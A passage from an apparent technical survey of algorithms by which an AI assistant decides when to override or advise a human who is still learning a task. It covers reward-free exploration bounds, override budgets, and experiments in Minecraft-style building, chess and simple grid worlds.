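Advice alone performed nearly as well as automation with perfect information. For the day trips, De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of advice's advantage over automation to the human ignoring bad suggestions, whereas automation puts bad changes straight into the plan.

That protection works only if the human can tell good advice from bad. The simulated humans knew their own reward functions. In the corridor, however, the human's estimate for going on is lower than for leaving, so by the formula they would reject good advice more often than not. The results support inferring the human's quirks rather than assuming them, but De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when the real human falls outside the model.

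### From a handful of goals to $10^{400}$

*AssistanceZero* scales this kind of planning to a large problem in which the human knows the goal. The task is to build houses in a world like the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the human sees the blueprint. There are about $10^{400}$ possible blueprints and more than 20,000 possible actions. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

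The researchers started with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error from the total reward. The resulting assistant built nothing useful. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to let the human do the building.

An assistant that learned to override by the same method could easily have the same problem. In the corridor example, forcing the human to the last room is a mistake in 99 games out of 100. A learner has to go through all those losses before the rare large gain raises its average.

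AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It is a neural network with four outputs:

- which action to take
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which block belongs in each position
- what the human will do next

During training, a tree search uses the last two outputs to simulate the consequences of each action, and the network learns to match what the search recommends. The network trains with simulated humans whose blueprints are known, so its guesses can be checked. In use, it observes only the human's actions.

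With one simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of each house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO variant built 7 per cent. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit came from searching during training.

Much of the work went into simulating the human. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished houses far too quickly. Models that imitated recorded players predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The final model used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them. After ten minutes it had completed 75 per cent of a house, compared with 80 per cent for real people and 41 per cent for the purely imitative model.

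The researchers then tested the assistant on real people, who each built the same house several times under different conditions. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked that the assistant learned from corrections. When they broke one misplaced block, it often removed the others.

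None of Chan's experiments had real participants, so this is much stronger evidence that a planner trained on simulated people can help real ones. But the participants here had a blueprint in front of them, whereas the human in the override problem is still learning. A network for that problem would also have to predict what the human has learned so far, and a real person's correction might only mean that they haven't tried the alternative.

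### An algorithm for overrides

No published algorithm appears to compute overrides for a human who is still learning the rewards of a finite episodic MDP. In 2019, Chan and colleagues named full MDPs as a natural extension of their bandit work. The closest papers each leave out part of the problem:

- In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the human orders an action and the robot executes one of its own choosing, which is the override protocol. But the human knows the reward.
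- *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does deal with exploration in a finite episodic MDP. Its planner influences people by controlling which records of past episodes they see, and never replaces their actions.
- *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) computes when to override a human in an MDP, given a model of how the human plays. That model stays fixed, so an override can improve the current game but can't teach the human anything.

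The algorithm below combines the hidden state from Chan with De Peuter and Kaski's method of drawing one possible human per simulation. The assistant compares a short list of plans, where a plan is any rule for when to override, such as "never" or "take the human to the last room once, then hold back".

```
GIVEN
  P(s' | s, a)         the dynamics
  r(s, a; θ)           the reward if the goal is θ
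  π(h | s, φ)          what a human with memory φ proposes
  U(φ, s, a, r, s')    how that memory changes
  PLANS                rules for overriding, including "never"
  GUESSES              a list of possible pairs (θ, φ)

ON EACH STEP, in state s, when the human proposes h:

  1. Update the belief
       weight each guess (θ, φ) by π(h | s, φ)
       draw a new list of guesses in proportion to the weights

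  2. Simulate
       for each plan in PLANS:
         repeat M times:
           pick a guess (θ, φ) at random
           play out this episode and all remaining ones:
             the simulated human proposes (h on the first step)
             the plan accepts or replaces the proposal
             P gives the next state
             add r(s, a; θ) to the total
             U updates φ
         value of the plan = average total

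  3. Compare overriding with waiting
       take the plan with the highest value
       a = what that plan does on this step
       (if there is a tie, a = h)

  4. Act, then update the memories
       execute a and observe s'
       in each guess, replace φ by U(φ, s, a, r(s, a; θ), s')
```

This computation does not use the real reward. In preemptive interaction, the assistant would choose before seeing $h$ and would do the first stage only on steps where it had let the human act.

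Take the map-learner in the corridor with 100 episodes left, and ignore whims. As before, the last room is worth 1 with probability 0.01, $-c$ with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 10. The assistant considers three plans:

| Plan | Expected reward over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Never override | 10.00 |
| Override once, in room one, then hold back | 9.99 |
| Take the human to the last room once, then hold back | 10.60 |

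The middle row shows why the algorithm compares plans rather than single actions. If the assistant forces one step and then stops, the human leaves from room two, having lost 0.01, so an assistant that judged each override separately would never make the first one. For larger environments, the list could contain one route to each place the human hasn't seen, and methods from research on reward-free exploration can shorten it.

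The assistant also has to run enough simulations. The trip is worthwhile only because of the 1 per cent of guesses in which the room is worth 1. With 100 simulations, there is a 37 per cent chance that none uses such a guess, which would make the trip look like a pure loss. In an example this small, the assistant can avoid the problem by calculating the average exactly. In a large one, it would need to simulate the rare, important goals more often and correct for that in the average.

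The greatest danger is a wrong $U$. Suppose the assistant is sure that the human is a map-learner, but the human is the Q-learner and loves the last room. As the previous section showed, the human still proposes to leave from room one after the first trip. A map-learner who loved the last room would never do that, so the first stage gives zero weight to every guess in which that room is worth 1. Those guesses disappear from the list, and nothing the human does later can bring them back.

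The assistant can guard against assuming the wrong type of learner by including the type in $\varphi$. If it initially considers both types equally likely, a proposal to leave room five rules out only a map-learner who loves it. The chance that the human loves the room then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The assistant still brings them back to check, because doing so loses only 0.04 if they don't love the room and gains about 84 over the remaining episodes if they do.

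## Which parts of the environment should the human see when any goal is possible?

The override algorithm needs a list of goals the human might have, with a probability for each. An assistant that has just met someone may have no sensible list. It could instead try to show the human enough of the environment that they can choose well whatever their goal is.

Research on reward-free exploration asks how much experience that takes. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem for a machine that works in two phases. First it plays episodes and records the states and actions, without any rewards. Then someone gives it a reward function, and it has to plan a good policy from its records alone. The records are good enough if, with probability at least $1-p$,

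$$V_1^*(s_1; r) - V_1^{\hat\pi_r}(s_1; r) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every reward function } r$$

Here $\hat\pi_r$ is the policy the machine plans for $r$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that policy may fall short per episode (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in ε-greedy).

Jin and colleagues had in mind engineers who often redesign a reward function by trial and error and don't want to collect new data each time. Their approach is attractive for assisted exploration because the machine decides where to go without using rewards, which the assistant can't see. The theorems below all concern a machine exploring alone, and nobody appears to have tested them as a way of deciding when to override a human.

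### Which states count

Some states are so hard to reach that no one can learn much about them, however well they plan. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. If a food stall in the town opens on one evening in a million, whichever way the newcomer drives, it is insignificant for $\delta = 1/100{,}000$, and the method ignores it.

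Ignoring such states loses little reward. With $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, there are $SH$ combinations of a state and a step. Each insignificant combination occurs with probability below $\delta$, and at most $H$ units of reward can follow it, so ignoring them all loses less than $SH^2\delta$ per episode. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which keeps this loss below $\epsilon/2$.

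### Learning a way to each state

The algorithm turns one problem without rewards into many problems with invented ones:

1. For each state $s$ and step $h$, invent a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. The policies it tries get better and better at reaching $s$ on time.
2. Change those policies so that, once they reach $s$ at step $h$, they pick an action at random.
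3. Pool the policies for all states and steps. Draw one at random, play an episode with it, record what happened, and repeat.
4. Estimate the dynamics from the records. If going left at the station led to the river on 30 evenings out of 40, the estimate is 0.75.
5. When a reward function arrives, plan with the estimated dynamics by working backwards from the last step.

Jin and colleagues prove that this covers the environment fairly evenly. If some policy takes action $a$ in a significant state at step $h$ with probability $q$, a recorded episode includes that action in that state at step $h$ with probability at least $q/(2SAH)$. The bound holds because one in every $SH$ policies aims at that state and step, those policies get there at least half as often as the best one could, and they then pick the action with probability $1/A$.

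The corridor has six states (counting "the episode is over"), two actions and a horizon of 5, so $2SAH = 120$. The walk through the far door would therefore happen at least once in 120 episodes on average, compared with once in 3.2 million under the human's whims.

### How many episodes it takes

Leaving out constants and logarithms, as in all the bounds that follow, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs at most

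$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$, whereas a learner with one known reward function needs only $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ when the dynamics are the same at every step. Being ready for any goal multiplies the number of episodes by the number of states.

A bus station with a hundred destinations shows where this extra factor comes from. Each ticket takes the newcomer to a random destination. All the destinations are almost equally likely, but the odds differ slightly from ticket to ticket. If the goal is known, the newcomer only needs to learn how much they like each ticket's destinations on average, which is one number per ticket. When the goal is unknown, they need the odds of all hundred destinations for each ticket, because any error in those odds could mislead them under some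 goal. Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from many such stations at the ends of a branching road.

Later algorithms drop the separate search for each state. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, propose RF-UCRL, which keeps a table of how wrong its value estimates could be. If $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, then, without discounting, the table is

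$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h,\; (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}$$

The square root is the uncertainty about where this action leads, and the sum is the uncertainty from the next state onward. $\beta$ is a confidence term that grows slowly with the number of visits. RF-UCRL always takes the action with the largest $E$ and stops when the largest $E$ at the start of the episode is at most $\epsilon/2$. The bound holds for every policy and every reward function at once. RF-UCRL takes about $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

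In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) save another factor of $H$ with their algorithm RF-Express, which replaces the square root with a term proportional to $1/n$. After 100 visits, the term has fallen to a hundredth of its original size instead of a tenth, so the algorithm moves on sooner to actions it has tried less.

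No algorithm can improve on that order if the dynamics can differ from step to step, because Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove a matching lower bound of $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$. The streets in the town don't change during an evening, and for fixed dynamics the requirement falls to $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. That figure is Ridel and Cohen's conversion of a result from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and it matches the lower bound of Jin and colleagues.

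However, these bounds are for records that work for every reward function simultaneously, while an assistant only needs records that work for the human's one reward function, even if it doesn't know what that is. Jin and colleagues left open whether a single fixed but unseen goal would take fewer episodes, and Ridel and Cohen's algorithm shows that it does. The algorithm explores without rewards and needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\epsilon$ episodes when the goal comes from a modest-sized list fixed in advance, which can be a list of one. The extra factor of $S$ appears only in the second term, so the algorithm needs fewer episodes than the earlier bounds once $\epsilon$ is below about $1/H$. The first term matches what a learner needs if it sees the rewards throughout, which *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts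 at $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$.

| What the experience must be good for | Episodes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal (original algorithm) | $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2 + H^7S^4A/\epsilon$ | Jin and colleagues |
| Every goal (RF-UCRL) | $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Every goal (RF-Express) | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | Ménard and colleagues |
| Every goal (lower bound) | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | Ridel and Cohen |
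| One fixed goal, rewards unseen | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\epsilon$ | Ridel and Cohen |
| One goal, rewards seen | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | Zhang and colleagues |

These bounds are useful for comparing how fast the requirements grow, but not for estimating how many evenings the human would need. For a world the size of the corridor and $\epsilon = 0.1$, RF-Express's formula gives 900,000 episodes, or nearly 2,500 years at one a day, and the constant in the proof is above two million before its logarithms. The corridor's dynamics are deterministic, so a handful of trips would show the human everything in it.

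### From coverage to overrides

Jin and colleagues note that a machine that visits every significant state and action often enough to learn the dynamics also visits them often enough to learn the rewards. The method can therefore be used with a human and an assistant, where the assistant decides where to go and the human supplies the rewards by experiencing them.

Take first an assistant that knows the dynamics. It can use a version of ZeroRMax, a simple rule that Jin and colleagues describe in an appendix:

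1. Count how many times each action has happened in each state, whoever chose it.
2. Invent a reward of 1 for any action with fewer than $m$ tries, and 0 for the rest.
3. Plan the rest of the episode to collect as much invented reward as possible.
4. If there is almost none to collect, or if the human's proposal collects as much as the plan, let the proposal pass. Otherwise, override it with the plan's action.

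ZeroRMax explores slowly when the agent starts without a model of the environment, with a bound that grows like $H^{11}$. An assistant that already has a model can plan the routes exactly, which avoids most of this slowness.

Suppose this assistant is paired with the map-learner in the corridor, with all counts at zero, $m = 1$, and a last room worth 1. On the first evening, the best plan is to go on in all five rooms, since that tries five new actions. The human discovers the last room and wants to go back. But nobody has tried leaving from any of the rooms, so the assistant spends the next five evenings making the human leave from room one, then room two, and so on. Over those evenings the human loses $0.85 + 0.86 + 0.87 + 0.88 + 0.89 = 4.35$ units of reward and learns nothing, because their estimate for leaving was right from the start.

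If the rewards vary from visit to visit, as dinners do, one try isn't enough, and the assistant has to spread its visits sensibly. Ridel and Cohen describe the ideal spread. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode includes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, leaving out anything that is impossible to reach. Then choose the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{h,s,a} \log \mu_h(s,a)$$

The logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero, so this policy can't neglect any part of the environment. If the dynamics are known, finding the policy is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve well.

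Ridel and Cohen use this policy to motivate their method for learning the dynamics, but the same calculation applies to learning rewards. After $N$ episodes under the ideal policy $\mu^*$, the human has tried each action about $N\mu^*_h(s,a)$ times, and their average for it is off by about one over the square root of that number. For any policy $\pi$, the errors add up to roughly

$$\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\sqrt{N\mu^*_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} \mu^\pi_h(s,a)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{SAH^2}{N}}$$

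The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because an episode has $H$ steps and the sum of ratios is at most $SAH$ for the ideal policy. So about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which is $SH$ times fewer than when the learner must also work out the dynamics for every possible goal. In a world the size of the corridor, that's a factor of 30.

In the theory, one machine has both the map of the dynamics and the rewards. Here the assistant has the map and the human has the rewards, so the smaller bounds apply only if they can combine the two. The simplest way would be for the assistant to show the human the map. If it can't, the human has to learn the dynamics from the same trips, and the larger bounds apply.

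An assistant that doesn't know the dynamics can use RF-UCRL or RF-Express unchanged, because both need only the states, the actions and the visit counts, all of which the assistant sees. It would execute the action with the largest entry in its table, whatever the human proposes, until the human has seen enough to satisfy the stopping rule. A less intrusive version would accept any proposal whose entry is close to the largest, though the published proofs don't cover this.

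*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses reward-free exploration with a human involved, but its AI only gives advice, and the human follows a fixed policy and never learns.

### The price of taking over first

Reward-free exploration treats mistakes made while exploring as free. For a human they are bad evenings.

Suppose the assistant takes full control at the start and keeps it until the human can act within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, then never overrides again. This takes $C/\epsilon^2$ episodes, with $C = H^3S^2A$ if the dynamics are unknown and the human's goal could be anything. Each of those episodes can lose up to $H$ units of reward. Each later one loses at most $\epsilon$. Over $K$ episodes,

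$$\text{Regret}(K) \le \frac{HC}{\epsilon^2} + K\epsilon$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means a longer takeover and better evenings afterwards. The derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $-2HC/\epsilon^3 + K$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\epsilon = \left(\frac{2HC}{K}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{Regret}(K) \le \tfrac{3}{2}\,(2HC)^{1/3}\,K^{2/3}$$

With this choice, the takeover accounts for a third of the bound and the imperfect evenings afterwards for the rest.

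Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who sees the rewards and explores well can keep regret to about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, or $HK$ if that is smaller, and that no learner can do better in the worst case, whatever the number of episodes. When the number of episodes grows a thousandfold, this learner's bound grows about 32-fold, while the bound for full control grows 100-fold.

| | Regret bound for $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
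|---|---|
| Full control first, dynamics unknown | 672,000 |
| Full control first, dynamics known and shared | 216,000 |
| A learner who sees the rewards and explores well | 39,000 |

These numbers are for a world the size of the corridor, again without constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. In the top row, the assistant is in control for about 45,000 episodes. With fewer than about 2,400 episodes in total, the same formula gives more than $HK$, the largest possible loss, so it gives no useful guarantee.

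The difference arises because someone who sees the rewards can drop an action as soon as it looks hopeless, and can keep collecting reward from good actions while learning about the others. An assistant that sees only visit counts can't tell a terrible restaurant from a wonderful one, so it has to treat them alike until it has finished exploring.

Still, a human who is stuck loses the same amount every episode (0.85 in the corridor), so their regret grows in proportion to $K$, and a takeover whose regret grows like $K^{2/3}$ will eventually do better. The $K^{2/3}$ rate applies to a schedule that ignores the human's proposals, not to assistance in general. As the win-stay-lose-shift player showed, an assistant can sometimes learn from the proposals everything it would have learned from the rewards.

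### A planner with a perfect memory

The theory assumes that whoever plans at the end remembers everything. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner may need to store on the order of $S^2AH$ numbers for the dynamics, but only $SAH$ for value estimates alone. For a world the size of the corridor, that is 360 numbers versus 60. People may well remember something closer to the value estimates, or even less.

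This matters because the machine can plan from its records in any order, but the Q-learner needed five trips down the corridor to learn what the map-learner learned in one. The assistant would have to choose $m$ and the order of the trips to suit the learner, using a model of how they learn.

Noisy rewards cause another difficulty because the bounds rely on averages that get more accurate with every visit, while a Q-learner with a constant learning rate gives older experiences less and less weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, the human's estimate of a noisy reward is never more accurate than a plain average of three visits, even after a hundred. If $\epsilon$ is too small for this level of accuracy, the assistant will conclude from its visit counts that the human has seen enough when the human still can't choose well.

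The assistant could lower its counts over time to allow for forgetting. Then the counts would keep dropping below $m$, and the assistant would never finish taking over.

### Places that no longer matter

Exploring the whole environment is wasteful if some goals have already been ruled out. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of 31 states. The learner starts in the middle, each move goes the wrong way a tenth of the time, and the only reward is at the right-hand end. A learner that moved at random never reached either end. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain without using the rewards, and its estimate of the best policy's value was nearly as good as that of a learner that could sample any state. But a related algorithm that was given the rewards concentrated on the right half and needed far fewer episodes to reach the same accuracy.

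An assistant that can't see the rewards may still be able to narrow down the goals. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows its goal is one of $M$ reward functions and must find a good policy for each. About $H^3SA\log M/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, compared with $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ when any goal is possible. With 100 states and 1,000 candidate goals, the learner needs about 14 times fewer episodes.

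Their algorithm makes two estimates for each goal of what its current policy would earn, one optimistic and one cautious. A wide gap between them means that the learner doesn't yet know how to serve that goal. After each phase, the algorithm multiplies the goal's weight by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{optimistic estimate} - \text{cautious estimate}}{H}\right)$$

and it picks goals to practise in proportion to their weights. None of this needs the human's actual rewards. The cautious estimates do need fresh data, and the algorithm plays eight repeat episodes for every new one, which would try most people's patience.

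Because the bound is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate goals, the biggest reduction comes from having a list at all. Shortening the list from 1,024 goals to 512 lowers the bound by only a tenth, and halving the bound requires shortening the list to 32.

An assistant that knows the dynamics can save the human more time by looking at where the candidate goals differ. If they all assign the same reward to leaving and differ only in the reward for the last room, the assistant should give the invented reward only for entering the last room. The human then makes one trip down the corridor instead of spending six evenings on a full tour.

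As the human gains experience, their proposals can shorten the list further. If the newcomer has eaten at a few steakhouses and keeps proposing somewhere else, the assistant can probably leave the other forty off the tour. This works only for things the human has tried, or things similar to them. It also relies on the assistant's model of the human. If that model is wrong, the assistant can, as before, permanently rule out the true goal.

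## How can an AI choose a few overrides out of many?

Even a short tour takes up part of the human's evenings, and few people would let an assistant override them as often as it liked. An override budget limits how often the assistant may step in, either to a fixed number, such as five overrides in total, or to a share of all steps.

Most research on using such a budget concerns a human who doesn't learn during the task and an AI that knows the reward or had access to it in training. The corridor calculations below extend these methods to a human who learns. The calculations leave out whims and haven't been tested by experiment.

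### A gate and a replacement

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a 2026 study of chess, splits the assistant's strategy into two parts. The gating function $g(s)$, between 0 and 1, is the probability of overriding the human in state $s$. The override policy $\omega(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing each action as the replacement. In the town, the gating function settles at which corners the assistant takes the wheel, and the override policy settles which way it turns. If the human's own policy is $\pi$, the two together take action $a$ with probability

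$$g(s)\,\omega(a \mid s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The budget $B$ is the largest share of steps on which the assistant may override, on average:

$$\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h)\right] \le B$$

The action with the largest $Q^*$ can be a poor replacement for the human's action, because $Q^*$ is the value of an action when all later play is perfect. In chess, a strong engine such as Stockfish would play the move with the largest $Q^*$, but if that move is a sacrifice, it leaves a beginner who won't find the follow-up worse off.

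The study therefore uses $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$, the values when the human plays the rest of the game. The gain from overriding with action $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If the assistant may override only once per game, the human really does play all the remaining moves, so the best replacement is the action with the largest $\Delta$. The best time to override is at the position where that gain is greatest, but the assistant can't be sure it has reached that position because a better opportunity might come later.

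The value $V^\pi(s)$ averages over the actions the human might take, which suits an assistant that decides whether to override before seeing the human's action. An assistant that sees the proposed action $h$ could use $Q^\pi(s,h)$ instead, to avoid using up an override when the human was about to take the right action.

When the assistant may override several times, $\Delta$ is an approximation, because it leaves out the effect of later overrides. The researchers still use it, and their assistant overrides whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold uses more of the override budget.

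### Twenty players and 600 games

The researchers trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games by players rated from 400 (beginners) to 2800. Given a position and a rating, it predicts which move a player of that strength would make and how the game would end. These predictions supply $\pi$ and $V^\pi$.

The first test simulated single overrides on 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. The value-aware move won more often than Stockfish's move at every rating. The difference was over 2 per cent for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 per cent for players rated 2400, who are better at following up Stockfish's moves.

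With several overrides per game, value-aware overrides did better than Stockfish's for simulated players rated 800, even when the assistant made half the moves, but for those rated 2400 they did better only up to a budget of 5 per cent. Above that, the assistant makes so many of the later moves that assuming human play is less accurate than assuming perfect play.

In the test with people, 20 players from chess clubs each played 30 games against the network, set to a similar strength. Each game started from a mid-game position, immediately after a human's move, Stockfish's move or the value-aware move. Among players rated below 2000, the value-aware move led to significantly more wins than either alternative. Among stronger players, it did about as well as Stockfish's.

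This is good evidence that the best replacement depends on who plays next. But it gives little indication of how much players would gain in ordinary games, because the researchers picked positions where they expected the value-aware move to be at least 20 per cent better. The players also received a board on which the move had already been made, so none of them experienced an override, and the study couldn't show whether people resent overrides or learn from them.

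### Four overrides may be worth nothing

The approximation for several overrides fails badly in the corridor, even if the assistant knows that the last room is worth 1. In room one, $\Delta = -0.01$ because the human would leave from room two, so the assistant does not override. An override in room five would gain 0.89, but the human never reaches that room.

Planning with $Q^*$ has the opposite fault, because it favours going on in every room, however few overrides the assistant has left. An assistant with four overrides would use them all to get the human to room five, and the human would then leave with 0.06 instead of 0.1.

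In a small environment, the assistant can avoid both errors by treating the number of overrides left, $k$, as part of the state. Let $W_h(s,k)$ be the most that the pair can expect from step $h$ onwards:

$$W_h(s,k) = \max\Big\{\underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q_h(s,a,k)}_{\text{hold back}},\;\; \underbrace{\max_a\, q_h(s,a,k-1)}_{\text{override, if } k \ge 1}\Big\}$$

$$q_h(s,a,k) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{h+1}(s',k)$$

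Working backwards from the last step fills in the whole table. For a human who never learns, the value of starting in room one is 0.95 with five overrides and 0.1 with four or fewer. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, so the researchers needed an approximation.

The jump is much larger when the human learns. The next table gives the best total over 100 episodes when the Q-learner has a learning rate of 1 and the last room is worth 1.

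| Overrides available in total | Map-learner | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 10.85 |
| 14 | 95 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 95 | 95 |

For the Q-learner, the first 14 overrides together add 3.4 units of reward, and the fifteenth adds 81.6. If the human had whims, the gap would be smaller, because the human would eventually take that last step unaided. Ranking overrides by their separate benefits and making as many as the budget allows is therefore the wrong way to choose them.

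### Advice that people may ignore

An assistant that only gives advice has a similar problem, because it can't count on the human to follow its next suggestion. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) illustrates this with two forks in a road.

Suppose that turning left at the town's first fork leads to a decent café, worth 0.5. Turning right leads to a second fork, with an excellent restaurant on the right, worth 1, and an awful one on the left, worth −1. Without help, the newcomer goes left and gets 0.5. If they reached the second fork, they would choose at random and get 0 on average.

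The best policy is to go right twice. Suppose the assistant recommends exactly that, and the human accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ (no longer the learning rate):

- With probability $1-\alpha$, they reject the first suggestion and get 0.5.
- With probability $\alpha$, they accept it and reach the second fork. There they accept again with probability $\alpha$ and get 1, or toss the coin and get 0 on average.

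The expected reward is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

This is more than 0.5 only if $\alpha > 1/2$. At $\alpha = 1/4$ it is about 0.44, so perfect directions leave the human worse off than no directions. Similarly, if an assistant with a single override forces the first right turn, it can't force the second, so it exchanges 0.5 for a coin toss.

Dieckow and Murena solve the problem by building the human's habits into the dynamics. If the assistant suggests $a$, the chance of reaching $s'$ becomes

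$$\alpha\, P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,b)$$

The assistant's best advice is the best policy for these altered dynamics. When the assistant doesn't know $\alpha$ or $\pi$, it keeps a belief over both and updates it after each of the human's actions.

In a small grid world with simulated users, this assistant did significantly better than one that recommended the best route, as long as users accepted no more than 30 per cent of suggestions. Its performance suffered most when it overestimated how often the user would accept. In another test, also with simulated users, each suggestion made users less willing to listen, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical states.

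Chen and colleagues, in their work on advice, let the probability of acceptance vary with the state and the suggestion, and include an explicit option to stay silent. They give two algorithms:

1. UCB-AD is for an assistant that knows everything except how often the human follows advice. It starts by assuming that they always do, plans the best advice on that assumption, and lowers its estimates as the human ignores suggestions. Apart from logarithmic factors, it gives advice that is more than $\epsilon$ below the best in at most about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. A general-purpose method that ignores the structure of the problem would need $H$ times as many.
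2. RFE-β is for an assistant that starts out knowing nothing. It uses reward-free exploration to gather records, then plans with a penalty $\beta$ for each piece of advice. It needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when the number of states is large. The same records serve for every value of $\beta$, so the human can ask for more or less advice without another round of exploration.

An AI that starts by assuming people always listen puts the human at risk in the early episodes, given Dieckow and Murena's findings on overestimating acceptance.

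Chen and colleagues prove that the assistant in the second algorithm gives advice only where the best advice from then on is worth at least $\beta$ more than giving none for the rest of the episode. Most people couldn't name a suitable $\beta$, so Chen and colleagues also let the human cap the number of pieces of advice per episode, for example at three.

They tested the algorithms on a version of Flappy Bird in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player went for stars but tended to hit walls, while the other avoided walls but missed stars. With a suitable penalty, the assistant advised the first player mostly where there were walls and the second mostly where there were stars. The simulated players followed most advice with probability 0.9, which is optimistic given that people in the experiment by Pandya and colleagues followed 4 per cent of suggestions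 on the spot.

### Spend early or spread out?

A human who learns can keep the benefit of an override, so its timing matters more. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this with two machines. The teacher had already mastered a task and could advise a student $n$ times. They limited the advice partly because they hoped to teach people eventually, and people have limited patience. They compared four rules:

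- Early advising spends the whole budget in the first $n$ states.
- Importance advising waits for states where the choice matters. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions, $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, according to the teacher.
- Mistake correcting also requires that the student is about to choose wrongly, so the student has to announce each action in advance.
- Predictive advising guesses the student's next action from past behaviour.

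The experiments used Pac-Man and a task called Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Predicting the student's actions was difficult, partly because students kept changing as they learned. In Mountain Car, the predictions were right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three actions.

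*Learning to Teach* (2017) continues this work with methods that learn when to advise. One reason it gives for avoiding mistake correcting is that a person playing a game can't be expected to announce every move. An assistant that intercepts the controls doesn't have this problem because it sees each proposed action.

Saving advice for important states can fail when the student needs help to reach them. In the corridor, importance rises from 0.85 in room one to 0.89 in room five. A teacher that advises only in states above 0.87 will never give any advice, because the student won't reach those states without it.

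Torrey and Taylor also noticed that advice helped students much more when they started with low estimates. Those who started with high estimates were busy trying everything else and were slow to repeat what the teacher had shown them. The human in the corridor starts with low estimates, like the students who gained more.

*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) compares the timing of interventions more directly, although its AI changes a learner's rewards, not its actions. The AI's goal is to make the learner prefer a particular arm of a ten-armed bandit. When it intervenes, it raises the reward for that arm and lowers the rewards for the others. It observes the learner's choices but not the learner's original rewards. The learner uses UCB and does most of its exploring early.

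Over 200 rounds, Banerjee and colleagues tried 20 interventions in the first 20 rounds, and 20 interventions spread evenly, one every 10 rounds. Both cost the same. They looked at three sets of rewards:

| Gap between the learner's favourite arm and the AI's | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Both schedules worked, and the early one scored higher |
| 0.24 | The early one worked better |
| 0.91 | The early one worked better, but the learner went back to its favourite after the interventions stopped |

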